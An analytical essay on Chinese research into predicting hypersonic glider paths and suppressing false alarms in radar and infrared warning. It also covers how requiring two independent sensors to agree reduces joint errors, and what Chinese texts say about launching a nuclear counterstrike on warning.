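A radar can take over tracking a target smoothly only if it receives a rough prediction of where the target will appear. The review *Trajectory Prediction Technology for High-speed High-maneuvering Targets* lists this handover, threat assessment and interception as purposes of path prediction. A ballistic warhead's path is fairly easy to predict. Once the engines stop, gravity is almost the only force on the warhead until it re-enters the atmosphere, so its position and velocity at one moment determine the rest of the path.

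A hypersonic glide vehicle uses the air to steer. To predict its path, a program also has to estimate lift, drag and bank angle, which is how far the vehicle has rolled to one side, and the vehicle can change all of these in flight. A simple formula shows how fast the uncertainty grows:

sideways distance ≈ ½ · a · tan(bank angle) · t²

Here *a* is the upward acceleration that lift must provide to hold the vehicle's height, and *t* is the time in seconds. At 3 kilometres a second and a height of 50 kilometres, *a* is about 8.3 metres per second squared. That is slightly less than gravity because the vehicle's speed around the curved Earth reduces the lift it needs. With a bank of 30 degrees held for three minutes, the formula gives a sideways shift of ½ × 8.3 × 0.577 × 180², or about 78 kilometres. Banking the other way would shift the vehicle just as far to the other side, so a defender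 who doesn't know which way it banks faces a gap of some 150 kilometres between the two possible positions. The formula ignores the loss of speed and the gradual change of heading.

The China Aerospace Studies Institute (2026), a US Air Force research centre, says radars on land, ships or aircraft seemingly cannot track gliders continuously, because gliders cross from one radar's field of view to another's too quickly. Speed can't fully explain the problem, since an intercontinental warhead is faster. The glider's low height matters at least as much, because the curve of the Earth hides it from each radar until it is within about 800 kilometres. The institute sees the difficulty of continuous tracking as a likely reason for American interest in tracking satellites in lower orbits.

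### The Early Warning Academy's predictor

In 2022 Zhang Junbiao and colleagues at the Air Force Early Warning Academy in Wuhan attracted wide attention with a neural network for predicting a glider's path. Their paper appeared in the Journal of Astronautics on 30 April, according to Chen's South China Morning Post report, *Chinese researchers say they have developed AI to predict course*. The network takes observations from the early part of a flight, filters out noise, gives most weight to the latest and most informative data, and calculates the most probable course for the final part. The researchers said an air-defence system using it could begin its response with three minutes to spare.

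Chen also reports that "the average missile stays within a target zone of 8km". The figure is probably the size of the area where the network predicts the glider will be, but Chen doesn't specify that here, or how far ahead the prediction reaches. If the 8km figure applies three minutes ahead, it would be impressive compared with the 78 kilometres that a moderate turn can produce.

The network could run on a laptop and produce a prediction within 15 seconds, according to the South China Morning Post. At Mach 12, the top speed in the simulated tests, a glider covers about 60 kilometres in that time. A Beijing radar researcher told the newspaper that the hot, ionised gas around a hypersonic missile can distort its radar echo and heat signal. This distortion would particularly affect a predictor that depends on small clues in the early flight data.

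The newspaper's description could suggest that the network learns about each missile from scratch as it flies. A companion paper shows a more usual approach. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *Research on Maneuvering State Recognition Method of Hypersonic Glide Vehicle*, first used equations of motion to build a library of glider paths with different starting conditions and controls. They divided the manoeuvres into eight classes and trained a network to recognise them from radar tracks. They then compared it with simpler networks:

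| Network | Accuracy on validation data | Accuracy on test trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Basic recurrent network | 77.5% | 58.3% |
| LSTM | 82.3% | 71.5% |
| LSTM with separate convolutional layers | 96.8% | 89.6% |
| Convolutional LSTM | 97.4% | 91.7% |
| Convolutional LSTM with attention (their design) | 97.8% | 92.4% |

Convolutional layers, which pick out short patterns in the track, account for most of the improvement. Attention, which gives more weight to the most informative moments, adds less than one percentage point. All five networks did worse on the test trajectories than in validation, even though Zhang Junbiao's team had simulated the test trajectories too. The best network still got 3,300 of 43,200 points wrong. These errors would matter most at the start of a turn, when a defender most needs to know which way the glider is going.

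Three minutes would help an interceptor battery's crew, but would hardly help a leader deciding on nuclear retaliation. The United States has also designed its glide weapons to carry conventional warheads. Path prediction is therefore mainly relevant to missile defence, as is most of the Chinese work on recognising warheads.

### Newer predictors, and gliders that choose their own turns

Later Chinese work tends to combine machine learning with physics. In *An intelligent trajectory prediction algorithm of reentry glide target based on control parameter estimation* (2023), Li Mingjie, Zhou Chijun and colleagues trained LSTM networks on a large set of generated paths to learn how a glider's control settings change over time. They then used equations of motion to turn the predicted settings into a path. In simulation, the average error was at most 1.4 kilometres and the largest error was 2.5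 kilometres. These errors are much smaller than Zhang Junbiao's 8 kilometres, but the abstract leaves out how far ahead the paths were predicted, so the task may have been easier.

*Intelligent trajectory recognition and prediction method for hypersonic glider vehicle* (2024) uses one LSTM network to recognise the manoeuvre, such as a skip, a weave or a steady turn, and then a separate LSTM method for each type to predict how the path continues. This could work well as long as the first network identifies the manoeuvre correctly. Xu, Pan and colleagues also add attention to an LSTM in *A Novel Hypersonic Target Trajectory Estimation Method*, so the main elements of the 2022 design have remained in use.

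A glider's path can also be predicted without machine learning. *Trajectory Prediction Based on Multi-model and Multi-intent Fusion for Hypersonic Gliding Targets* (2024) uses several hand-built flight models and a list of possible intentions, such as attacking a particular target or avoiding a defended area. It uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each combination of model and intention as the glider moves. For example, if the glider turns towards one of two possible targets, that target becomes more likely and the predicted path towards it gets more weight. An operator could inspect these probabilities, which is harder with a neural network. The method's weakness is that somebody has to put the right intention on the list beforehand.

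*Space-based deep learning multi-model tracking of hypersonic targets* (2026) addresses the earlier problem of tracking the glider. It starts from the finding that a single motion model can't stably follow a vehicle making S-shaped or C-shaped turns to avoid certain areas, so it uses deep learning with several models to track the vehicle from space.

Attackers can use machine learning too. Engineers program much of a glider's manoeuvring before launch, according to the China Aerospace Studies Institute's *PRC Research on AI-Enabled “Intercept Avoid” Technologies For Hypersonic Missiles*, but researchers at Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics have proposed neural networks to help gliders evade interceptors. If an adversary's gliders used such networks, a Chinese predictor trained on a library of standard turns might have no example of the turn a glider made.

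## False alarms and the question of independent confirmation

A warning centre must first decide whether there is a missile at all before it can identify a warhead or predict a glider's path. It can report a false attack or miss a real one. When China planned to retaliate only after nuclear explosions on its territory, a false alarm could not start a nuclear war, but an early-warning counterstrike removes that protection. China Books Review's *The Bomb Is Back* (2026) notes that experts widely regard launch under attack as raising the risk of war by false alarm, and that China used to criticise the posture.

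### The detection threshold

A radar picks up random noise even when nothing is in front of it, and the noise occasionally spikes. Software therefore compares each reading with a threshold and reports only those above it.

Many radars set the threshold relative to the noise around each reading. The radar splits the space it searches into small cells. For each cell, the software divides the power of the echo by the average power in the neighbouring cells and reports a detection if the ratio is greater than a number T. If the noise rises everywhere, the average rises too, so the rate of false detections stays about the same.

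Two standard formulas show the effect of changing T, for ordinary random noise and a target whose echo varies from scan to scan:

chance of a false detection in an empty cell = e^(−T)

chance of detecting a real target = e^(−T / (1 + S))

S is the target's average echo power divided by the noise power. The table uses S = 20 and a hypothetical radar that checks 10 million cells per scan.

| Threshold T | False detections per cell | False detections per scan | Chance of detecting the target |
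|---|---|---|---|
| 13.8 | 1 in a million | 10 | 52% |
| 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 64% |
| 4.6 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 80% |

Lowering the threshold from 13.8 to 4.6 lets the radar detect more targets but produces ten thousand times as many false detections. Engineers need a stronger signal or more evidence to detect more targets and reduce false detections at the same time. If the echo were five times as strong, the radar would detect the target 87 per cent of the time even at the highest threshold.

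Most false detections don't lead to a false report of nuclear attack, because later stages of processing discard them. But those stages also use thresholds, such as how long a track must last before the system alerts an operator, and each threshold involves the same trade-off.

### What sets off an infrared satellite

An infrared satellite applies its threshold to brightness rather than to radar echoes. *A Review of False Alarm Suppression Technology for Infrared Early Warning Satellite* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2020) examines what can wrongly push a reading over that threshold. Most of the team work at the Air Force Early Warning Academy, where the lead author, Li Wenjie, was a doctoral student studying the use of warning equipment.

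They use the definition in a Chinese handbook of military testing terms, which says a false alarm occurs when noise or interference crosses the threshold and the receiver indicates a signal although there is no target. To get the false alarm rate, they divide the number of false alarms by the system's running time, so two false alarms in 1,000 hours would be a rate of 0.002 an hour.

The handbook's definition leaves out an important kind of mistake, which is misreading a real launch as a threat. In January 1995, Russian radars correctly detected a Norwegian research rocket, but Russian officers feared it was an American missile. The American warning instruction covers such cases in a separate step, discrimination, in which analysts decide whether a real launch is a threat.

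The review lists four past incidents:

| Date | What happened | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | Three American command centres received warning of a missile attack | A technician ran a simulated Soviet attack on the live system |
| 3 June 1980 | American screens showed a randomly changing number of incoming missiles | A faulty computer chip |
| 26 September 1983 | A new Soviet satellite system reported an American launch | Sunlight reflected off high clouds |
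| 2 December 1990 | An American satellite warned of a missile, hours before Iraq fired Scuds | A B-52 bomber in flight |

The review presents all four as satellite false alarms, but the first two came from computers on the ground. In 1979 the three centres agreed only because they were all receiving the same bad data. According to the review, staff found that the alarm was false by checking the original data, which was possible only because the system still had it.

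The review adds that in 2014 America's main infrared warning satellites recorded more than 8,000 infrared events, of which only 403 were missiles. The other 95 per cent give an idea of how much harmless heat a warning centre has to sort through. They weren't all false alarms, since a satellite can record a fire or an explosion without anybody reporting an attack.

Li and his co-authors divide the causes of false alarms into the environment and the system. In space, the Moon and sunlit spacecraft can be bright at the wavelengths the satellite detects, and they can move across its view much as a missile would. In the air, thin clouds of ice crystals can reflect sunlight straight at the satellite, and a sensitive detector may pick up a fighter jet's exhaust. On the Earth's surface, the sources include forest fires, factory heat, and glare from snow, desert or a calm sea. The causes within the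 system are electronic noise, which engineers can reduce but not eliminate, and hardware or software faults.

The team discuss five groups of remedies, the simplest of which is to clean up noise in the image. A median filter, for example, replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, which removes isolated bright dots. Operators can also recalibrate the detector in orbit by pointing it at something of known brightness, such as the Moon or empty space. Other software removes the background, which is fairly easy over open sea but much harder over broken cloud.

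Another group of remedies changes when software applies the threshold. The usual method applies it to each image and then tries to join the surviving dots into a path. The alternative, "track before detect", follows every candidate first and applies the threshold to its whole path. A missile too faint to pass the threshold in any single image can pass it over ten images. According to the review, this method produces fewer false alarms and misses, but needs so much computing that it can hardly run in real time.

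The last two remedies use artificial intelligence. One would use past satellite and ground-station data to predict equipment failures. The other is a classifier that engineers would train to recognise common causes of false alarms, using records of hot spots on the ground, reflective surfaces, weather and satellite orbits. When something crossed the alert threshold, the classifier would compare it with those records. If it matched a known fire, for instance, the program would notify the operators and log the event for later training. The operators would still make the judgement. This is sensible, because a classifier that could cancel alerts might cancel a real one if a missile rose from near a burning forest.

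None of the five remedies uses another kind of sensor as a check. The review mentions ground radars mainly to explain that satellites are better because they watch a larger area and give earlier warning. This focus is natural in a paper about satellites, but most of the remedies would not have helped in 1979, because an image filter cannot catch a simulated attack that enters the system after the sensors.

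### The Moon, and 11,480 fires

The team also studied particular sources of false alarms. *Radiation characteristics analysis of space false alarm sources for infrared early warning* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2019) covers the sources in space, and the later review relies on it for its account of the Moon and sunlit spacecraft. Richter and Tom describe its subject as the "radiological" causes of false alarms, which could mislead readers, since the radiation is infrared and has nothing to do with radioactivity. According to Richter and Tom, the study was meant to help engineers build software that can identify a false source. The Moon is a relatively easy case because its position is known years ahead.

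Fires are harder because nobody knows where the next one will be. *Radiation Interference Characteristics of Sub-pixel Fire Points on Infrared Early Warning Satellite* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2021) calculates how bright fires would look to a satellite modelled on American early-warning satellites. Each pixel covers about a square kilometre of ground, so even a large fire usually fills only part of one. The paper uses two narrow wavelength bands, around 2.7 and 4.3 micrometres, where the atmosphere blocks much of the Earth's own radiation.

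They compared the plume of a Titan IIIB, an American space rocket, at a height of 18 kilometres with the 11,480 fires that an American scientific instrument had detected within the satellite's field of view in August 2018. In the shorter band, 45 of the fires were brighter than the plume. In the longer band, 723 fires, or about 6 per cent, were brighter, and the brightest was roughly thirty times as bright as the plume.

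Software could reject most fires by comparing brightness in the two bands. The rocket was about three times as bright in the shorter band as in the longer one, after allowing for the atmosphere. The median brightness of the fires was about six times higher in the longer band. But the hottest fires also shine more strongly in the shorter band, so the comparison is least reliable for some of the fires most likely to cause an alarm. Movement also helps distinguish the two, because a rocket, unlike a fire, soon leaves the pixel where it started.

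The team placed their hypothetical satellite at 100° west. Nearly two years after the study appeared, China moved TJS-7 to almost the same position. This may be a coincidence, since 100° is a round number and an obvious place to observe North American fires from. Either way, a Chinese satellite there would have to cope with the kind of fires the team studied.

### Lowering the threshold where a target should be

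In 2021, Liu Hongliang and two co-authors published a radar method that, according to Richter and Tom, combines several scans inside a "prediction gate" to reduce false alarms. A companion paper, *Cognitive target detection method based on tracking information* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), explains how such a gate works. It starts from the fact that a radar searching empty sky needs a high threshold, whereas tracking a target gives a rough prediction of where it will appear next. The team works at the Beijing Institute of Radio Measurement, which designs radars.

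Their software estimates the target's position and speed, projects them forward to the next scan, and marks out a region, called the gate, around the predicted point. The software lowers the threshold inside the gate, most of all near the centre, where the target is most likely to be.

The danger is that the target disappears and the software keeps following noise. The team refer to earlier methods in which the threshold could run out of control at that point and fill the operator's picture with false tracks. They prevent this by fixing the chance that noise keeps a dead track alive. The software deletes a track after three scans without a detection, so if P is the chance that noise produces a detection somewhere in the gate during one scan, then:

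chance of a false track surviving = 1 − (1 − P)³

The team allow a 10 per cent chance, which gives P = 0.035. The software therefore tolerates a false detection in the gate about once in 29 scans.

In simulation this raised the chance of detecting the target from about 52 to about 80 per cent. The range at which the radar could hold a track half the time grew from 134 to 200 kilometres. The simulated targets flew at aircraft speeds, 100 and 300 metres a second, so the radar may not improve as much against warheads.

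Combining scans can reduce both false alarms and missed targets. Suppose noise produces a detection in the gate in 3.5 per cent of scans, and a real target in 80 per cent. If the software requires two detections in three scans, it accepts noise only about 0.35 per cent of the time and the target 90 per cent of the time. At one scan every ten seconds, waiting for all three takes 20 seconds longer than deciding on the first. *组网雷达多帧检测前跟踪算法研究* (Wang, Yi and Kong, 2019) applies track-before-detect, a more elaborate way of combining scans, to a network of radars. In its simulations, the network could detect echoes 2.5 to 4 times weaker than the usual method could.

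These gains apply to random noise, which rarely appears in the expected place on successive scans. More scans don't help rule out a real object that isn't a missile. In October 1960 the American warning radar at Thule in Greenland reported a missile attack after detecting the rising Moon, which appeared on every scan.

Liu's team also assume that the target is already known to exist, which is reasonable for an aircraft that the radar has followed for ten minutes. In nuclear warning, its existence is the thing in doubt. If engineers used a satellite alert to open a gate for a radar, the radar would accept weak echoes that it would normally reject, and because it did so on the strength of the alert, its confirmation would be much weaker evidence. Liu's team don't propose this, and their gate comes from the radar's own track. But using one sensor to direct another is a common idea in Chinese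 work on networked radars, and a warning centre could unintentionally make its sensors less independent this way.

### Which mistake worries Chinese authors more

In *Fear of False Negatives* (2018), Lora Saalman, a China specialist at the EastWest Institute, an American research organisation, found that Chinese authors worried more about missing an attack than about false alarms. The finding is based on 904 Chinese-language writings about artificial intelligence and autonomy in military systems. Richter and Tom still use it, and contrast it with American military analysts' greater concern about false alarms.

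Saalman calls her survey a "preliminary review", and its breadth limits what it can show about nuclear warning. The writings came from a wide range of institutions, including a tank engineering academy, a fibre-optics laboratory and a naval aviation institute. Most of these institutions have little reason to discuss false nuclear alarms. An engineer writing about how to find a tank in a photograph will worry about missing the tank. The figure of 904 covers the whole collection and doesn't show how many authors had compared the two risks in nuclear warning.

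Saalman also uses "false negative" more broadly than a radar engineer would. In an interview with Gady (2018), *Lora Saalman on How Artificial Intelligence Will Impact China’s Nuclear Strategy*, she described a fear of being unable to anticipate an attack and respond quickly enough, including the fear that another country's new technology would catch China off guard. A government can have that fear and still set its satellites' thresholds cautiously. She added that Chinese military planners recognise the danger of false positives, particularly those caused by an enemy feeding false information into their systems.

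Later evidence supports her finding in part. Richter and Tom observe that the 2020 *Science of Military Strategy* treats rapid response and high alert as essential but hardly mentions false alarms. They also cite a Rocket Force research director who won praise for removing security measures that slowed command and control. Liu's 2022 paper also fits her finding, since its method detects more targets while holding the rate of false tracks fixed.

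Li Wenjie's team, most of whom work at the academy that trains China's warning officers, published papers on false alarms in 2019, 2020 and 2021. In their review, they warn that false alarms make operators less vigilant and could lead to a mistaken counterattack. In 2021, a writer in the *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' newspaper, used the 1980 and 1983 incidents to argue against automated nuclear retaliation.

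The most likely explanation is that concern about false alarms grew as China acquired a system that could produce them. Li's team note that the United States and Russia discovered the problem through years of operating satellites, and China had few if any warning satellites when Saalman collected her material. A proper test would repeat the survey with newer papers, limit it to missile warning, and count how many authors discuss each kind of error.

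### Two sensors, each wrong once in a thousand

Requiring two different sensors to agree can prevent far more false alarms than improving each sensor's filters, as long as the sensors don't make the same mistakes. Suppose an infrared satellite and a radar observe the same harmless events, and each mistakes one in 1,000 for an attack. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same event only once in a million events (1/1,000 × 1/1,000).

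Now suppose that 1 per cent of each sensor's errors have a cause that affects both, such as a software fault or a solar storm. If p is each sensor's error rate and s is the share of errors with a common cause, then approximately:

chance that both are wrong = s × p + ((1 − s) × p)²

With p = 0.001 and s = 0.01, the probability of a joint mistake is 0.00001 + 0.00000098, or about 11 in a million. Shared errors account for ten of those eleven. A 1 per cent overlap therefore makes a joint mistake about eleven times as likely as it would be if the errors were fully independent.

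The error rates in the table below are invented, and the last column assumes 8,000 reviews a year, the number of infrared events that American satellites recorded in 2014.

| Share of errors with a common cause | Both sensors wrong, per million reviews | How often, at 8,000 reviews a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | Once in 125 years |
| 0.1% | 2 | Once in 63 years |
| 1% | 11 | Once in 11 years |
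| 10% | 101 | Once in 15 months |
| All | 1,000 | Eight times a year |

A joint error wouldn't necessarily lead to a launch, because people would still have to believe the warning. They would probably doubt a report of one missile in peacetime but might believe a report of two hundred during a war over Taiwan.

If 1 per cent of errors remain shared, halving both sensors' error rates would cut the figure from 11 in a million to about 5. Leaving the sensors as they are and cutting the shared portion to 0.1 per cent would reduce it to 2 in a million. A designer may therefore gain more by keeping the two sensors' computers, software and operators separate than by improving the sensors.

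If one faulty program interprets all the data, it can introduce the same errors into both the satellite and the radar warnings, even if the two sensors work on different physical principles. In the 1979 incident, an extreme case, data from one simulated attack reached three command centres at once.

### Does China require two kinds of sensor to agree?

Richter and Tom argue that China probably has no firm rule of dual phenomenology. To apply such a rule, a command centre must know which sensor produced which data. Chinese engineers have instead focused on fusing data into a single output, and some Chinese analysts hope that artificial intelligence will separate real attacks from false ones. With only minutes to decide, operators might trust a fused verdict with a high confidence score and skip the slower comparison of two separate assessments. Richter and Tom also find that Chinese proposals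 for reducing false alarms are mostly technical, and they think the PLA may prefer such fixes because political or regulatory safeguards would take more time.

They state this finding more confidently in their summary than in their conclusion. In the summary, they write that the Chinese posture "likely lacks dual phenomenology safeguards". In the conclusion, they write that the question is "difficult to assess with high confidence", and that China does not seem to be pursuing robust requirements of this kind as a strategic priority. The second version is easier to defend, because a country can have a rule without making it a priority, or have one that it would drop under pressure.

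As Richter and Tom acknowledge, China has the infrared satellites and large radars needed for a two-sensor rule. They also accept that fusing data doesn't rule out separate checks, and American practice combines the two. Under the instruction that Hayes analyses, a satellite control station fuses data into event reports, and a separate centre correlates reports from different sources. Infrared and radar coverage are still rated separately, each as green, yellow or red according to how much of the threatened area the sensors cover. An American commander can therefore see when infrared coverage is good but radar coverage is poor. Chinese engineers could design a display the same way, but nobody outside China knows whether they have.

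The Chinese fusion papers are weak evidence because most of them concern missile defence. The lack of Chinese writing about a confirmation rule is weaker evidence still. Ji (2025), in *Tracking the DF Express*, counts the construction of missile silos among the Chinese government's most closely guarded secrets. Analysts found the silos in satellite pictures, but a rule for confirming an attack would not be visible in such pictures. Kulacki (2024), in *Some Things You Need to Know About that New York Times Article*, warns that interpreting Chinese publications is less objective than looking at pictures.

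A rough calculation shows that finding no mention of a two-sensor rule in open journals is only weak evidence that China lacks one. Suppose an analyst starts with even odds that China has such a rule, and thinks that if it did, there would be a 10 per cent chance of finding it in those journals. If there is no rule, the analyst will certainly find nothing. After finding nothing, the analyst should lower the probability of a rule from 50 per cent to 0.9 / (0.9 + 1), or about 47 per cent. If the PLA published freely enough to make the chance of finding the rule 80 per cent, finding nothing would lower the probability to about 17 per cent.

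A better reason to doubt that China has a strict rule is that its known radar cover is thinnest on the northern approach to the new silos. A strict rule would require China to wait for radar confirmation of an American missile attack from the north, which might come only ten minutes before impact, or never. Planners who built the warning system partly to save those silos would be tempted to make an exception. They could also keep the rule and accept that in some attacks China would have to retaliate after the explosions, as it always planned to. More north-facing radars would make a strict rule more practical.

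Even a written rule can be relaxed in a crisis. In peacetime, the American instruction requires operators of the regional missile warning system to take two separate actions, such as pressing a button twice, before they release a report. In a crisis or war, the site commander may reduce this to one. This procedure is meant to prevent accidental messages and is not part of dual phenomenology, but a Chinese commander might relax a confirmation rule in the same way.

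Richter and Tom name three kinds of evidence that would suggest China has a two-sensor rule. The first is signs that fused results are used only to advise or support the people assessing an attack, not as the basis for nuclear use. The second is separate algorithms for each type of sensor, such as one for infrared data and another for radar data. The third is more discussion of false alarms by political leaders. They find few of these signs at present.

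There is a little more evidence of the first two than their conclusion suggests. The classifier Li's team propose would only advise operators, but it works on satellite data, not a fused result. Some Chinese papers on recognising warheads use a separate classifier for each sensor before combining the answers, but they do so to choose targets for interceptors.

The clearest political statement Richter and Tom cite comes from Zhou Bo, a retired PLA senior colonel at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. In 2024 Zhou argued that false alarms would become more likely if all the major powers raised the readiness of their nuclear forces. Richter and Tom read this as indirect criticism of China's own posture. But Zhou has left the PLA, and Chinese leaders have not publicly raised the same concern about their own warning system.

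## What Chinese texts say about early-warning counterstrike and whether it has been adopted

A rule for confirming an attack matters most if China intends to launch before the incoming missiles hit. The Chinese government has never said publicly that it does. Two military textbooks and two government white papers published between 2013 and 2025 are relevant to the question, but only the oldest openly discusses launching before impact.

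### The 2013 passage

The 2013 *Science of Military Strategy* says on page 175 that China may "quickly launch a nuclear missile retaliatory strike" (快速发射核导弹反击) once an enemy has fired nuclear missiles at it, before the warheads arrive and explode. This is what the Pentagon means by an early-warning counterstrike, although the passage doesn't use the term 预警反击. The book is by the strategic research department of the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's top research institute. *The Chinese Military Updates Chinese Nuclear Strategy*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, gives the Chinese text of the passage with an English translation.

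The text allows early-warning counterstrike only "when conditions are prepared and when necessary" (条件具备且必要时). Those conditions were not in place in December 2013, since China launched the first of its probable warning satellites about three years later. The text describes a future option, and its verb, 可 ("may"), permits that option without requiring it.

China must also have truly ascertained (确实判明) the enemy launch. The version in Cheng (2025), in *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture*, has "truly ascertaining", which is closer to the Chinese than UCS's "confirming". Of all the passages on warning and rapid launch in the four texts, this comes nearest to a rule for confirming an attack. It sets a high standard but doesn't say how to meet it, including which sensors to use, how many must agree, or who makes the judgement. An officer might think it was enough for a satellite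 and a radar to agree, or for a system combining sensor data to report an attack with 97 per cent confidence.

The aim is to spare China's nuclear forces greater losses and improve their ability to retaliate. The text also warns that American plans for fast, long-range conventional strikes could leave China in a "passive position" (被动地位) if the United States aimed them at Chinese nuclear missiles. Page 148 lists "strategic early warning and rapid response" (战略预警和快速反应) among the capabilities China should build. Both terms reappear in the government's white papers, but the sentence about launching before impact does not.

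Cheng, who wrote the paper as a research associate at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, cautions that Chinese military texts don't necessarily reflect what the country's leaders think. But China restricts public discussion of nuclear weapons, so the academy probably could not have published the idea if leaders had found it unacceptable.

The passage may also be partly for foreign readers. Two pages earlier, the same authors recommend "an appropriate degree of ambiguity" (适度模糊) about China's nuclear strength and the timing of its retaliation (核反击时机), because an opponent who has to guess finds it harder to make decisions. A published hint that China might launch before impact gives opponents more to guess about, whether or not China has a plan to do so.

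### Three meanings of "strategic early warning"

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the white paper *China's Military Strategy* (中国的军事战略) on 26 May 2015. It carries more authority than a textbook, but its language is much vaguer. In it, the government promised to improve "strategic early warning" (战略预警) for its nuclear forces. Two days later, Tong Zhao wrote in *Strategic Warning and China's Nuclear Posture* (2015) that no earlier white paper had made this promise, and he offered three readings of "strategic early warning".

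The government could have meant satellites and radars like those of the United States and Russia, which would let China launch on warning. It could have wanted similar sensors for missile defence, without changing when it would retaliate. Or it could have meant warning from analysts that war is coming, based on signs such as an enemy's mobilisation. That kind of warning comes days or weeks ahead and would suit the old practice of raising the alert level in stages.

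"Rapid response" (快速反应) is equally ambiguous. Zhao traces the term in white papers back to 2004, when its meaning was unclear. Analysts believed that China planned to retaliate days or even a week after an attack, so "rapid response" could have meant cutting that delay to a few hours, without launching before impact.

China has since built satellites and large radars, which make it hard to believe that the government meant only signs of mobilisation. The 2020 textbook also treats 战略预警 as the detection of missiles and aircraft. But the hardware doesn't show whether the purpose is a counterstrike or missile defence, and China may well want both.

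### What the 2020 textbook leaves out

The National Defense University, which trains senior PLA officers, published its *Science of Military Strategy* in 2020. Cheng quotes the book as saying that the strategic missile force should keep "a relatively high alert state at ordinary times" and be able to launch soon after receiving an order. According to Richter and Tom, the book also describes a rapid reaction as critical for reducing losses and seizing the initiative in a counterattack.

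None of this determines when the order to fire would come. A missile crew that can fire within ten minutes of an order could receive it before the first enemy warhead explodes, or an hour afterwards if the crew survived. High alert is necessary for an early-warning counterstrike, but it is also useful to a country that intends to retaliate only after it has been hit.

Cheng finds that the 2020 textbook doesn't mention early-warning counterstrike, though the earlier one did, and takes this to mean that China wants more readiness without committing itself to launching before impact. That reads too much into the omission. Cheng attributes both textbooks to the Academy of Military Science, but the 2020 one comes from a different institution and may not have been meant as a revision of the academy's text.

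Comparing the 2020 edition with the university's own 2017 edition is safer. In a comparison that Cheng cites, the China Aerospace Studies Institute found that the 2020 edition had dropped references to limits on China's nuclear forces. The omission fits the growth of the arsenal but has little bearing on when China would launch.

Omissions from official Chinese texts have misled analysts before. When the government left its no-first-use pledge out of a 2013 defence white paper, some foreign analysts suspected a change of policy. Yao Yunzhu, a retired PLA major general, replied that the paper had a different format from earlier ones. The 2015 edition included the pledge again.

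### The engineers who use the term

The term 预警反击 appears in less authoritative texts, technical papers from the Rocket Force University of Engineering. Cheng cites four from 2016 to 2020, all with 预警反击作战 ("early-warning counterstrike operations") in the title. The papers propose ways to score such an operation, for example by how well warning information supports it or how much each piece of equipment contributes. They call it a "new form" of active defence and argue that it would let China strike back without waiting for a nuclear explosion.

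These papers are the best evidence that the Pentagon took its term from Chinese military usage. They come from the service that would fire the missiles, and the earliest came out before China began building its desert silos. But all four appear to share a co-author, Chen Guiming, so they may represent one research group rather than a broad movement in the Rocket Force. They also don't establish that China has adopted early-warning counterstrike, because engineers can work out how to evaluate an operation long before anyone decides to adopt it.

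### The November 2025 white paper

On 27 November 2025, the State Council Information Office published *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, the government's first white paper on arms control in 20 years. It says China is improving "strategic early warning, command and control, missile penetration, and rapid response", along with the survivability of its forces. This list is almost the same as the one in the 2015 paper, although China built about 320 silos and launched several probable warning satellites in the decade between them.

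Robert Rust, in UCS's *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, takes the paper's description of the nuclear force as "lean and effective" (精干有效), a traditional phrase, as a sign that policy is unchanged despite the larger arsenal. The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) notes that the passage on warning and rapid response touches on the American claim about launch on warning but "falls short of confirming" it. Both readings are fair, but the continuity of the language is weak evidence of continuity in the plans, because a government that has always described its nuclear forces in general terms could keep the same wording through a real change of posture.

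The State Council Information Office also describes Chinese defence policy as a commitment to "striking only after being attacked". The English probably translates 后发制人, an old maxim about gaining the upper hand by letting the opponent move first. Like the no-first-use pledge, the maxim doesn't specify whether a country counts as attacked when the missiles take off or when they land.

The white paper is clearer about who decides, describing the command of nuclear forces as "highly centralized" and saying that units act strictly on the orders of the Central Military Commission. If that holds in a crisis, a base commander who received a satellite alert could not launch without the commission's order. Cheng also thinks Xi Jinping is unlikely to delegate launch authority in advance, because Xi has centralised power and his repeated purges of Rocket Force leaders suggest he doesn't trust them.

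### Would launching before impact be a first use?

The academy wrote in 2013 that launching before impact is consistent with China's long-standing policy (一贯政策) of no first use. The passage doesn't explain why, but three pages earlier the academy wrote that China would use nuclear weapons only after an enemy "uses nuclear weapons against us". Both statements can be true only if launching nuclear weapons counts as using them. The Rocket Force engineers make the same assumption when they define an early-warning counterstrike as a response to an enemy's first strike.

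This argument is good if the nuclear attack is real, and it usually holds even if "use" means an explosion. Suppose an enemy launches at noon and its warheads land at 12:30. A Chinese intercontinental missile launched at 12:20 would land at about 12:50, so the enemy would be the first to launch and the first to cause a nuclear explosion. Only a Chinese missile with a much shorter flight, such as one fired at Guam within a few minutes of the alert, could explode first.

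The argument fails if the warning is wrong:

| What is happening | Who launches nuclear weapons first | Whose explode first | Would launching before impact keep the pledge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear missiles are flying towards China | The enemy | Usually the enemy's | Yes, if launching counts as use |
| Conventional missiles are flying towards China, and China mistakes them for nuclear ones | China | China's | No |
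| No missiles are coming, and the warning is false | China | China's | No |

The requirement that China must have truly ascertained the launch of nuclear missiles is meant to guard against the last two cases. But leaders can act only on what they believe, and if they are mistaken, China would break its pledge even though they acted in good faith. This could hardly happen while China planned to wait for explosions before retaliating. If it launches before impact, it keeps the pledge only if the warning is correct.

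China's no-first-use pledge applies "at any time and under any circumstances", which leaves no obvious exception for an honest mistake. A defender of the posture could answer that a pledge is about intentions, and that a government which sincerely believes it is under nuclear attack doesn't intend to strike first. That argument might affect how historians assign blame, but it would not help the country China had hit, which would probably retaliate.

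Zhao wrote in 2015 that China might detect incoming missiles without knowing whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads, or whether they were aimed at its nuclear weapons or at other military targets nearby. This uncertainty is smaller for a launch from Montana, because the United States has no conventionally armed intercontinental missiles. It is greater for shorter-range missiles and hypersonic gliders, which American forces would be much more likely to fire in a war over Taiwan.

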